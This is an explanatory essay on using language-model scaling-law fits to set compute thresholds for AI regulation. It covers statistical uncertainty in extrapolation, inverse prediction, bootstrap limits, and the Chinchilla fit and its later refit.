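# Setting AI policy thresholds from scaling fits to a few training runs

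## What a scaling fit is and what a threshold asks of it

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a machine-learning model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train several small models and fit a curve to the results. They use this curve, called a scaling fit, to predict how a much larger model will perform before paying to train it. Governments and AI companies have begun to write rules that apply once a model passes a threshold, such as the 10^25 arithmetic operations named in the European Union's AI Act. A scaling fit is one of the few tools that could show in advance where to set a threshold, but it is hard to know how far to rely on a curve fitted to a handful of small models.

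### Training runs, compute and loss

A training run is one complete training of one model, and it gives one point for a fit. Two numbers describe its size. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. D is the number of tokens, meaning words or parts of words, that the model processes during training. Together they give a good estimate of the training compute, C, which developers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic):

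C ≈ 6·N·D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict the token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each.

The European Commission (2025) gives developers this rule in its guidelines on the AI Act. In one worked example, training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The rule suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token, and it ignores some computation that grows with the length of the input text. Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission accepts any method the developer judges accurate to within 30%.

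The quantity on the other axis is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, and the loss is its average error. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains the error on each token as surprise, which is −log2 of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprise of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. The loss is the average surprise over all the tokens, so lower is better. For a scaling fit, developers measure it on text that they kept out of the training data. Perplexity is the same measure before taking the logarithm, so loss is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

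Loss measures only part of a model's performance. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. How a developer splits text into tokens also affects loss. Splitting the same text into more, shorter tokens spreads the surprise over more of them and lowers the loss per token, so two developers' losses need a correction before they are compared.

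### The two formulas

The simpler form of scaling fit has compute as its only input:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss that the fit predicts for a run of compute C. E is the floor, or irreducible loss, which no amount of scaling would remove. Some of it comes from uncertainty in language, since no predictor can always get right whether the next word of a letter will be "Tuesday" or "Wednesday". The excess loss is L − E. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the excess loss falls as compute grows.

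Moving E to the left and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On axes where each step multiplies by ten, excess loss therefore falls in a straight line, and Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, state the same fact as a multiplier: ten times the compute multiplies excess loss by 10^(−α).

Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the floor is 1.7, the exponent α is 0.1, and a run of 10^21 FLOP reaches a loss of 2.7, an excess of 1.0 over the floor. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the excess by 0.79. The predicted loss is 2.49 at 10^22 FLOP, 2.33 at 10^23, 2.20 at 10^24 and 2.10 at 10^25. Halving the excess takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about a thousand times as much here.

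The straight line appears only after subtracting the floor, which can't be observed directly and must be estimated in the same fit as A and α. In the invented example, ignoring the floor and fitting a line to the raw losses between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would give an exponent of about 0.03 instead of 0.1. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that in practice this mistake can easily understate exponents more than twofold.

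The other standard form separates model size from data:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

E is again the floor. The term with N is the error from using a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and the term with D is the error from training on too little text. A and B set the sizes of these errors, and α and β set how fast each one shrinks as N or D grows. (A and α are different numbers here from those in the compute formula, although papers use the same letters.) When either parameters or data are scarce, adding more of the other soon stops helping.

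The two-input formula reduces to the one-input form when a developer splits a fixed compute budget C optimally between parameters N and tokens D. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the split. If compute is proportional to N times D, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). With this split, both error terms fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so their sum has the one-input form with exponent αβ/(α+β). If α and β are both 0.2, the exponent on compute is 0.1, and parameters and tokens should each grow as the square root of compute.

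So L(C) describes runs that divide their compute between parameters and data well, or at least all in the same way, but real runs divide it differently. The Commission's worked examples include a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, and another with 2.6 billion parameters trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens. Their compute is nearly equal, at about 1.3 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Neither formula implies that their losses are equal, but a cutoff stated in FLOP treats them almost alike.

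A fit is also specific to one training recipe. Zhao describes scaling laws as regularities within a controlled family of experiments, which become useful when the architecture, data mixture, training algorithm, tokenization and test stay comparable. A new data mixture can change both the fit's floor and its exponent. A developer can hold the recipe fixed across its own runs, but a regulator can't hold it fixed across all the developers its rule covers.

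### Few runs and a long reach

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, divide the process of producing a scaling fit into four stages: design the recipe, train models at several sizes, measure their loss, and run an algorithm to search for the parameter values (E, A, α and so on) that bring the curve closest to the measurements. The compute form has three unknown parameters and the size-and-data form has five. The datasets often have only a few dozen points, and some have far fewer.

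Cost limits the number of points in a scaling fit. Each point is a whole training run, and training a leading model can cost millions of dollars, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of publicly released models. Developers therefore build a scaling ladder, a planned series of runs of increasing size that stops well short of the model they plan to build. In a ladder with runs at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, the top run uses 90% of the total compute. Adding a run at 10^23 FLOP would take nine times as much compute as the other four runs combined and add only one point to the fit.

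The extrapolation factor is the compute of the run being predicted divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. For a ladder that ends at 10^22 FLOP, a forecast for 10^25 FLOP has an extrapolation factor of 1,000. Zhao and Ren show that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast with each further power of ten, and uncertainty about the floor widens it more. The usual check is to fit the curve without the largest run and see whether it predicts that run. On this ladder, the check tests extrapolation by a factor of only 10, far less than the 1,000 the forecast requires.

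### From compute to risk

Policymakers worry that a model could help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon, and they use compute as a proxy for that danger. This relies on three inferences: that compute predicts loss, that loss predicts capability, and that capability predicts risk.

A scaling fit addresses only the inference from compute to loss, for which the evidence is good. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes a strong correlation between pretraining compute and log-perplexity. But even this relation changes over time, because better methods reach the same loss with less compute. Some rules try to correct for this by counting effective compute, which adjusts raw compute so that models with the same predicted performance get the same figure.

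The relation between loss and capability is looser. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a dangerous skill may show in only a tiny share of it. Post-training also changes what the model can do without affecting the pretraining loss. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks, well enough to forecast scores on existing benchmarks, but does not reliably predict performance on an individual task. *Prescriptive Scaling* attributes much of the variation to post-training, so two teams with the same budget can end up with models that have very different capabilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that laws on advanced AI largely assume that larger pretraining runs are the path to more capable models.

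Researchers know least about the step from capability to risk. Erben and colleagues call it poorly understood. They add that it changes even when the models stay the same, because a given capability poses less risk to a society that has built better defences.

Each inference adds its own kind of error. Adding training runs to the fit will narrow the estimate of loss but won't reduce the error in the other two steps, so a very precise scaling fit can still support only a rough guess about danger.

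### Reading the curve backwards

A developer usually starts from compute. It has a budget of 10^25 FLOP, puts that number into the formula and gets a loss. A regulator who wants to set a compute cutoff starts from the other end. Some level of loss or capability seems to call for oversight, and the regulator needs the compute at which models will arrive there. Solving the formula for C gives

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

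Inverting the fit changes the exponent from α to 1/α, or from 0.1 to 10 in the invented example. Suppose the true excess loss is 10% above the fitted curve at every scale. The developer's forecast for 10^25 FLOP is then wrong by 0.04 on a loss of 2.10, an error of less than 2% that few people would object to. But the compute at which models reach a loss of 2.10 is 2.6 times what the regulator calculated. The curve is so nearly flat at large scale that a small uncertainty in loss becomes a large uncertainty in compute, which is the quantity the regulator needs to set a cutoff. If the regulator starts from a capability instead, someone must first translate that capability into a loss, and the error in that translation is magnified in the same way.

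Developers also read the curve backwards, for example to work out the budget for a target loss. They soon find out whether they were right, because they train the model. But a cutoff can stay in law for years before anyone trains a model that would show it is misplaced.

### What a cutoff measures and what it does

A regulator can avoid inverting the fit by basing the rule on loss or capability instead of compute, but these measurements become available later. A developer can estimate compute while planning a run, and outsiders such as the data centre's owners can check it. A loss cutoff needs no conversion into FLOP, but the developer knows the loss only once training is under way and must use a fit forwards, from compute to loss, to predict whether a run will cross the cutoff. A capability cutoff is much more closely tied to the harm, but it depends on tests of an existing model, so it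 comes too late to govern whether the model should be trained.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) would use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and capability as the main basis for requiring more safety measures. In principle they would prefer to limit risk directly, as American aviation rules do with a ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but they judge risk estimates for AI too unreliable to base decisions on. In the earlier *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also proposed a very large compute figure as a first way to find models of concern. They wanted the scope to include other features over time, since good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

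What happens when a developer crosses a threshold matters as much as what the threshold measures. Crossing a trigger brings reporting, testing or other scrutiny while development continues, as with the AI Act's compute figure. A limit is a threshold that developers may not cross until they have met stated conditions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards, and Kaplan describes an accompanying commitment in which a laboratory would not pass a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

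The same error in a fit has different consequences depending on whether the threshold is a trigger or a limit. A trigger set too low makes some developers do paperwork and tests for harmless models. If it is too high, it misses models that should have been examined, though a regulator can keep another way to reach them. The AI Act, for example, allows officials to classify a model below the figure as posing systemic risk. A limit set too low stops work that was safe to continue, while one set too high allows developers to train the model it was meant to prevent.

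## A compute cutoff worked out from five runs

Suppose a regulator wants to oversee models with a pretraining loss of 1.7755 or lower, and uses five training runs to estimate how much compute it takes to reach that loss. All numbers here are invented. The runs used 10^19, 10^19.5, 10^20, 10^20.5 and 10^21 FLOP. Assume for now that the regulator knows the loss floor is 1.70, so the target excess loss is 0.0755. The fitted exponent is 0.15, and the excess loss at 10^20 FLOP is 0.60.

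Reducing the excess loss from 0.60 to 0.0755 divides it by about 8, which lowers its base-10 logarithm by 0.9. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the logarithm by 0.15, so the reduction takes 0.9/0.15 = 6 tenfold increases. The best estimate of the cutoff is therefore 10^26 FLOP, an extrapolation to 100,000 times the compute of the largest run.

Real runs don't fall exactly on a curve, so we assume they scatter around this one by 0.01 in log10 of excess loss. That is about 2.3% of the excess, or 0.014 in the loss of the run at 10^20 FLOP. The regulator would estimate this figure from the residuals, the gaps between the runs and the fitted line.

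### The uncertainty in the slope

With the floor known, the fit is an ordinary straight-line regression. Let x be log10 of compute, x̄ its average over the n runs (here 20) and s the scatter. The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. For the slope it is

SE(α) = s / √S, where S = Σ(x_i − x̄)²

S measures how widely the runs are spread along the compute axis. The five runs give S = 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5, so the standard error is 0.01/√2.5 = 0.0063, about 4% of the exponent. Doubling the spacing between runs quadruples S and halves the standard error.

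For a point on the line at some other compute x*, the standard error of log excess loss is

SE(x*) = s·√(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/S)

At 10^26 FLOP this is 0.01 × √(0.2 + 14.4) = 0.038. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, which grows with distance from the middle of the runs.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, a study of scaling fits to very small language models, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write the same forecast as a weighted sum of the measurements. The weight on run i is 1/n + (x* − x̄)(x_i − x̄)/S. For a forecast at 10^26 FLOP, the weights on the five runs are −2.2, −1.0, 0.2, 1.4 and 2.6, from smallest to largest. Any error in the largest run shifts the forecast by 2.6 times as much. If only that run's log excess loss were 0.01 too high, which is also about 0.01 in the loss itself, the estimated cutoff would rise by half, to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

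Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% range when the scatter is known. Here the regulator has to estimate the scatter from five residuals. Fitting the line's height and slope takes two of the five pieces of information, which leaves three degrees of freedom. An estimate of scatter based on so little is often much too small, so the t distribution gives a larger multiplier, 3.18 for three degrees of freedom. With only three runs, there would be one degree of freedom and the multiplier would be 12.7.

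The 95% range for the exponent is therefore 0.15 ± 0.020. At 10^26 FLOP, the range for log excess loss is ±0.12, which puts the loss between 1.757 and 1.800, a spread of only 2.4%.

### From a range of loss to a range of compute

The regulator needs a range along the other axis: all the values of compute at which the true curve could plausibly reach the target loss. Fieller's method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, finds them by asking at which x the target lies inside the 95% range around the fitted line ŷ(x):

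(y_target − ŷ(x))² ≤ t²·s²·(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

Replacing ≤ with = gives a quadratic equation in x, and its two solutions, 25.28 and 26.94 for the five runs, are the ends of the range. The cutoff could therefore lie anywhere from 1.9 × 10^25 to 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a 45-fold range. Where to place a rule within that range is a separate decision. If the regulator had used 1.96 instead of 3.18, the range would have looked only 10-fold. With three runs, at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, the range would cover eleven powers of ten.

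Almost all the width of Fieller's range comes from uncertainty in α. The cutoff lies 0.9/α powers of ten above the middle run, which is 0.9/0.170 = 5.3 at one end of the range for α and 0.9/0.130 = 6.9 at the other. The uncertainty of ±0.12 in log excess loss becomes about ±0.8 in log compute because the inversion divides it by 0.15. If the exponent were 0.30, with the same scatter and a target equally far from the runs in compute, the top of the range would be 6.5 times the bottom.

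The division also makes the range lopsided. Its lower end is a factor of 5 below the best estimate and its upper end is a factor of 9 above, because a small decrease in α moves the cutoff further than an equal increase. If the scatter were 0.075 instead of 0.01, the range for the slope would include zero and the range for the cutoff would have no upper limit. That would be correct, because the runs would not have shown that loss falls with compute.

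This calculation has two versions. JMP's *Inverse Prediction with Confidence Limits* (2026), a manual page that recommends the method for bioassays (tests of a substance's effect on living things), gives limits for either an expected or an individual response. The 45-fold range is for the expected response, which is the curve itself. The individual response is the loss of one future model, which scatters around the curve, so its range is wider. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, uses this second version and inverts the prediction interval, the range for a single new measurement. This adds 1 to the terms under the square root, which, at this distance from the runs, widens the range only from 45-fold to 51-fold.

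### A slightly different floor

So far the floor has been 1.70. Suppose it is 1.75 instead, and the regulator fits the line again. The target is still a loss of 1.7755, because loss is what can be measured, but it is now only 0.0255 above the floor. The table compares the best-fitting curves for four assumed floors. The losses of the five runs are set exactly on the curve with floor 1.70, so that the table shows the effect of the floor alone.

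| | Floor 1.65 | Floor 1.70 | Floor 1.75 | Floor 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at 10^19 FLOP | 2.546 | 2.548 | 2.550 | 2.552 |
| Loss at 10^19.5 | 2.414 | 2.413 | 2.412 | 2.412 |
| Loss at 10^20 | 2.301 | 2.300 | 2.298 | 2.297 |
| Loss at 10^20.5 | 2.205 | 2.205 | 2.204 | 2.203 |
| Loss at 10^21 | 2.124 | 2.125 | 2.126 | 2.127 |
| Exponent | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.164 | 0.174 |
| Compute for a loss of 1.7755 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^28 | never |

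The curve with a floor of 1.75 matches every run to within about 0.002, far less than the scatter, but it puts the cutoff 130 times higher. Its steeper exponent would by itself lower the cutoff, but the target is close to the new floor, where each further drop in the curve takes far more compute. With a floor of 1.78, the curve still matches the runs to within 0.004 but never reaches the target, however much compute is used.

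The floor appears in the raw losses only as a bend, which is slight over a hundredfold range of compute. If the regulator fits the floor along with the other two numbers, the floor's standard error is about 0.24 by the usual linear approximation, three times the excess loss that defines the cutoff. The 45-fold range treats the floor as known, so it understates the uncertainty a regulator would face. Without outside knowledge of the floor, the five runs put no upper limit on the cutoff.

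The same problem can arise with far more data. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models, some with about a billion parameters, to study how they cope with faulty hardware. None of the models came close enough to the floor for the fit to identify it, so the researchers fixed it at about 1.5. They report that this had no qualitative effect on their results, which is plausible for comparisons made mostly within the range of their runs. The choice of floor could still change a compute cutoff set far beyond that range.

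Lourie and colleagues drew several independent samples, each with 128 runs at sizes of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each sample. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, mostly because their estimates of the floor varied. The researchers conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the loss begins to level off. In a comparison of two model designs, the one that was worse at every size tested appeared eventually to overtake the other when each had its own fitted floor, but not when they shared one. Mlodozeniec and Frei find that near-optimal fits to four published ladders give widely different forecasts.

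### More runs or a larger one

The regulator could pay for more training. The cheapest improvement is to repeat all five runs. Another is to add one run at 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times the size of the largest so far. The last column below gives the floor's standard error if the regulator has to fit the floor too.

| Runs | Extra compute (FLOP) | 95% range with floor known | Width | Standard error of floor |
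|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | none | 1.9 × 10^25 to 8.6 × 10^26 | 45-fold | 0.24 |
| Each of the five twice | 1.5 × 10^21 | 4.1 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^26 | 7-fold | 0.17 |
| Five plus one at 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6-fold | 0.04 |
| Each of the five 69 times | 9.9 × 10^22 | 8.7 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.3-fold | 0.03 |

Repeating the runs doubles S, which cuts the standard error by about 30%, and raises the degrees of freedom from three to eight, which lowers the t-multiplier from 3.18 to 2.31. Each effect contributes about half of the improvement. Repetition is worthwhile when there are only five runs, but adding more soon does little to lower the multiplier, which can never fall below 1.96.

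The single large run helps mainly because it uses far more compute than the other five. It raises S from 2.5 to 10 and cuts the extrapolation factor from 100,000 to 1,000. It also narrows down the floor much more than repeating the ladder once does, but it doesn't settle whether the floor is 1.70 or 1.75. A curve with floor 1.75 fitted to all six runs misses the smallest by 0.016, which is seven times as much as before but still within the scatter at that size. This curve puts the cutoff at 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

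The large run costs 69 times as much as the original ladder. According to the table, the regulator would do better to spend that money on 68 more repetitions of the small runs. That conclusion holds only if excess loss follows a power law exactly. Repeating the small runs would reveal the floor by averaging out the scatter until a bend of about 0.3% in excess loss became visible, and a slight departure from a power law could produce or hide a bend that small. The run at 10^23 FLOP would also provide evidence about what happens above 10^21, which more small runs would not. For a cutoff that may stand for years, that evidence is worth more than the formula accounts for.

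Between these extremes, a developer can choose the sizes and number of runs to improve the forecast. Lourie and colleagues expect a few widely spaced sizes to be far more informative than many close together. They also work out how to divide a compute budget among sizes when each measurement is the best of several attempts with different settings. Their example has four sizes, each using four times as much compute per run as the one below, and forecasts one step beyond the largest. The best plan gives the largest size about 20% fewer runs than the next one down but three times the compute. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) chooses runs one at a time, using the uncertainty left by earlier runs to pick the next, and aims for accuracy at the target scale instead of a good fit everywhere.

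A regulator might also get the exponent from theory. If it knew both α and the floor exactly, the original five runs would narrow the cutoff to a 1.5-fold range. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more training data. It uses two measurable properties of text: how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how much prediction improves with longer contexts. The predictions match results from small models trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. But they give the exponent for data, and a compute cutoff needs the exponent for compute. The measured properties also have errors. For the Wikipedia text, one of them is 0.265 ± 0.016, a margin of 6%, while the standard error of the slope from five runs is already 4%.

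### Bootstrap intervals

The t-multiplier assumes the scatter follows a bell curve. Many researchers avoid this assumption with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. A computer draws at random from the five runs, five times, putting each run back before the next draw, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a line to the new set and records the cutoff, then repeats the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recorded cutoffs is the percentile interval. In another version, the computer keeps all five compute values and adds a randomly drawn residual to the fitted line at each one.

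Resampling whole runs with replacement is unreliable when there are so few. Ignoring order, five runs can produce only 126 different sets. A third of the draws leave out the largest run, which affects the forecast most. About one in ten contains only two different runs, so the line passes exactly through both. With three runs there are only ten possible sets, and two thirds of the draws contain only two different runs. A fit that includes the floor has no unique solution for those draws, because it needs at least three different runs.

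Drawing residuals avoids these gaps, but the resulting range is too narrow. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014), a guide by a statistician at Google, explains why. The line is fitted to the same points the residuals are measured from, so the residuals are smaller than the true scatter, by a factor of √((n − p)/n) when the fit has p parameters. For five runs and two parameters this is 0.77. The percentile interval also lacks the t distribution's allowance for uncertainty in the estimated scatter, which shrinks it by a further factor of 1.96/3.18 = 0.62. Together these cut the interval to about half its proper width on the log scale. A bootstrap of the five runs would give roughly a 6-fold range for the cutoff instead of 45-fold, and its "95%" interval would miss the true value nearly a quarter of the time.

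Even for the average of five numbers, Hesterberg calculates that the percentile interval misses 7.7% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%. Widening the percentiles helps, but coverage is still poor with five observations. Hesterberg remarks that people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, which is backward.

Resampling also can't capture uncertainty about anything the researcher holds fixed. McCourt and colleagues used 1,500 resamples for each level of hardware faults, but they held the floor fixed, so their intervals leave out any uncertainty about it. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) resamples only the larger runs held out to test its curves and keeps the curves themselves fixed. The paper states that its intervals omit uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the laws. A reader who sees "95% bootstrap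 interval" next to a forecast needs to find out what the researchers resampled.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

The 45-fold range includes only sampling error, which comes from having just five runs that scatter independently around a curve of the right shape. Other errors can be larger without making the points fit the curve any worse.

The random seed is the number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Training the same model with another seed gives a slightly different loss. If each run in a ladder has its own seed, some of this noise appears in the residuals, mixed with everything else that makes runs differ. If all the runs share one seed, any effect common to them shifts the whole line and doesn't appear in the residuals. Lourie and colleagues kept their seeds and data order constant, so the spread among their runs comes mainly from other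 settings. Measuring seed noise takes several runs of the same size. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, an early study of models with up to 85 million parameters, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) trained five times at each size when adapting their models to language tasks, and used a bootstrap that accounts for the grouping.

Tuning causes a more awkward error because it tends to skew results in the same direction. Developers choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, before training starts, and small models are more sensitive to them than large ones. Lourie and colleagues found that at 4 million parameters only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried 4 settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they saw a clear law that extrapolated poorly, and it took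 256 to get an accurate one.

A developer who tunes too little will therefore make the small models look worse than they should, which makes the curve too steep. Ivgi and colleagues saw this on a question-answering test, where the fitted slope was −0.30 ± 0.07 with settings borrowed from a large model and −0.22 ± 0.01 after they tuned each size separately. The same proportional change in the regulator's example would lower the exponent from 0.15 to 0.11 and raise the cutoff from 10^26 to about 10^28 FLOP.

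A fit may be biased even when its residuals are small. Suppose poor tuning raises excess loss by 5% in the smallest of the five runs, and that this effect shrinks steadily to zero in the largest. The points still lie on a straight line, but the line is steeper, with an exponent of 0.161. The estimated cutoff falls to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half its true value, and the calculated interval is about as narrow as before.

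The formula itself may also be wrong. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests power laws against exponential curves and finds that the exponential's squared error is at least five times larger in all but one case. This is good evidence against exponentials, but many other curves look like a power law over two powers of ten and depart from it over the next five. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas by fitting them to low-compute runs and predicting 112 high-compute ones. Its own formula was off by 0.60% on average, and the standard size-and-data formula by 3.9 times as much, or about 2.3%. At the regulator's target loss of 1.7755, an error of 2.3% is 0.04, more than half of the excess loss that defines the cutoff.

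## The Chinchilla scaling law and its refits

The regulator in the last section had five invented runs. The Chinchilla law, the best-known real scaling fit, is based on more than 400 runs, but for two years its published parameters were inaccurate enough to misplace some compute cutoffs by a factor of 46. The law came out of a dispute about how to spend a compute budget, and it has been much more reliable for that purpose than for predicting loss.

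### Bigger models or more data

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute. They concluded that as the compute budget C increases, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

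Developers took the advice. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) credits that advice with influencing the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) should both grow roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the model and its training text should each be about 3.2 times larger. At the budgets they studied, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

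The table applies each team's published figures to four budgets. The Kaplan columns assume the batch size Kaplan's team recommended. A batch is the text a model processes between updates.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan: parameters | Kaplan: tokens | Hoffmann: parameters | Hoffmann: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 2.9 billion | 58 billion |
| 5.76 × 10^23 (Gopher) | 485 billion | 198 billion | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
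| 10^25 | 3.9 trillion | 430 billion | 280 billion | 5.9 trillion |
| 10^26 | 21 trillion | 800 billion | 890 billion | 19 trillion |

The two teams' recommended model sizes differ by a factor of 1.6 at 10^21 FLOP and by a factor of 24 at 10^26. Small runs would therefore have given little evidence of which team was right, although Hoffmann and colleagues did train a model of each recommended size at 10^21 FLOP, and theirs finished with the lower loss.

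Kaplan and colleagues had warned against extrapolating their curves this far. Their formula for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than their formula for data allows, so at least one of them must fail by the point where the two cross. They put that point at about 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They also wrote that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust the scaling laws.

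### Three ways to estimate the same exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent on model size, the a in N ∝ C^a, by three methods.

The envelope method trains models of fixed sizes, each for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the researchers noted the size of the model with the lowest loss. A power law fitted to those sizes gave an exponent of a = 0.50.

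For the parabola method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. At each budget, loss is higher for very small and very large models than for those in between. The paper fitted a parabola to loss against model size at each budget and took the size at the lowest point. It then fitted a power law to the nine sizes as a function of compute, which gave an exponent of a = 0.49.

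The formula method fits the size-and-data form directly to the final losses of all the runs. The published result was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

with loss in natural-log units, each worth 1.44 bits. An optimiser, a program that adjusts parameters step by step to reduce an error, searched for the five numbers from many different starting points. The error it minimised was the Huber loss, which limits the influence of runs that lie far from the curve. The exponent on model size follows from the fit as β/(α+β), which is 0.46.

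Of the three methods, only the formula predicts a loss for any combination of size and data, so a regulator would want to use it to set a cutoff. It also had by far the narrowest interval. Hoffmann and colleagues resampled their data 100 times and reported the middle 80% of the estimates, which ran from 0.488 to 0.502 for the envelope method, from 0.462 to 0.534 for the parabola method, and from 0.454 to 0.455 for the formula method. The envelope and formula intervals don't overlap, although both methods estimate the same quantity from many of the same runs.

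To test the advice, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, about 190 times the largest budget in the parabola method. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. This is good evidence that Gopher was too big for its budget, but weaker evidence for any particular exponent, because the team had only two comparable runs at that scale. Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, which accounts for some of the gain.

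### A refit from the dots on a chart

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI tried to repeat the formula fit using data from a chart in the Hoffmann paper. The chart shows each run as a dot, with its position giving the model's size and compute and its colour giving the loss. They converted the chart to a format that stores every dot's coordinates and colour, then used the axis labels and colour scale to convert these to size, compute and loss. The scale has only 256 colours, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01, and the size axis has no tick marks. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five with unusually high losses, all large models trained on very little text.

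| | Published fit, before rounding | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α (model size) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 | 1293 |
| β (data) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The refit moved the floor and the data exponent by about four standard errors each. Its value of a agrees with the envelope and parabola methods, and so does the amount of data it recommends. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with, whereas the original formula implied about 70.

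The narrow published interval for a was another sign that something had gone wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that 240 runs should give an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider than the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so making the interval 50 times narrower would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. That is 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500.

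One of the Hoffmann paper's lead authors then confirmed the cause. The optimiser was meant to minimise the sum of the errors over all the runs, but the team had given it the average. Averaging doesn't change which parameters are best, but it makes every improvement hundreds of times smaller. This kind of optimiser stops when improvements become small enough, so it stopped before it reached the best fit. The same thing happened on each resampled dataset, and because the parameters barely moved from their starting values, the 100 estimates came out nearly identical.

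The Chinchilla paper also rounds β to 0.28, from the 0.2849 given in comments left in its source file. For a model trained on 10^11 tokens, this raises the data term by 13%. Rounding accounts for most of the published formula's poor fit to the reconstructed runs, but the unrounded version still fits significantly worse than the refit.

The diagnosis is secure now that it has been confirmed, but the new parameters are less certain. They were fitted to an imprecise copy of just over half the runs, and that copy is one of the four ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei found ambiguous.

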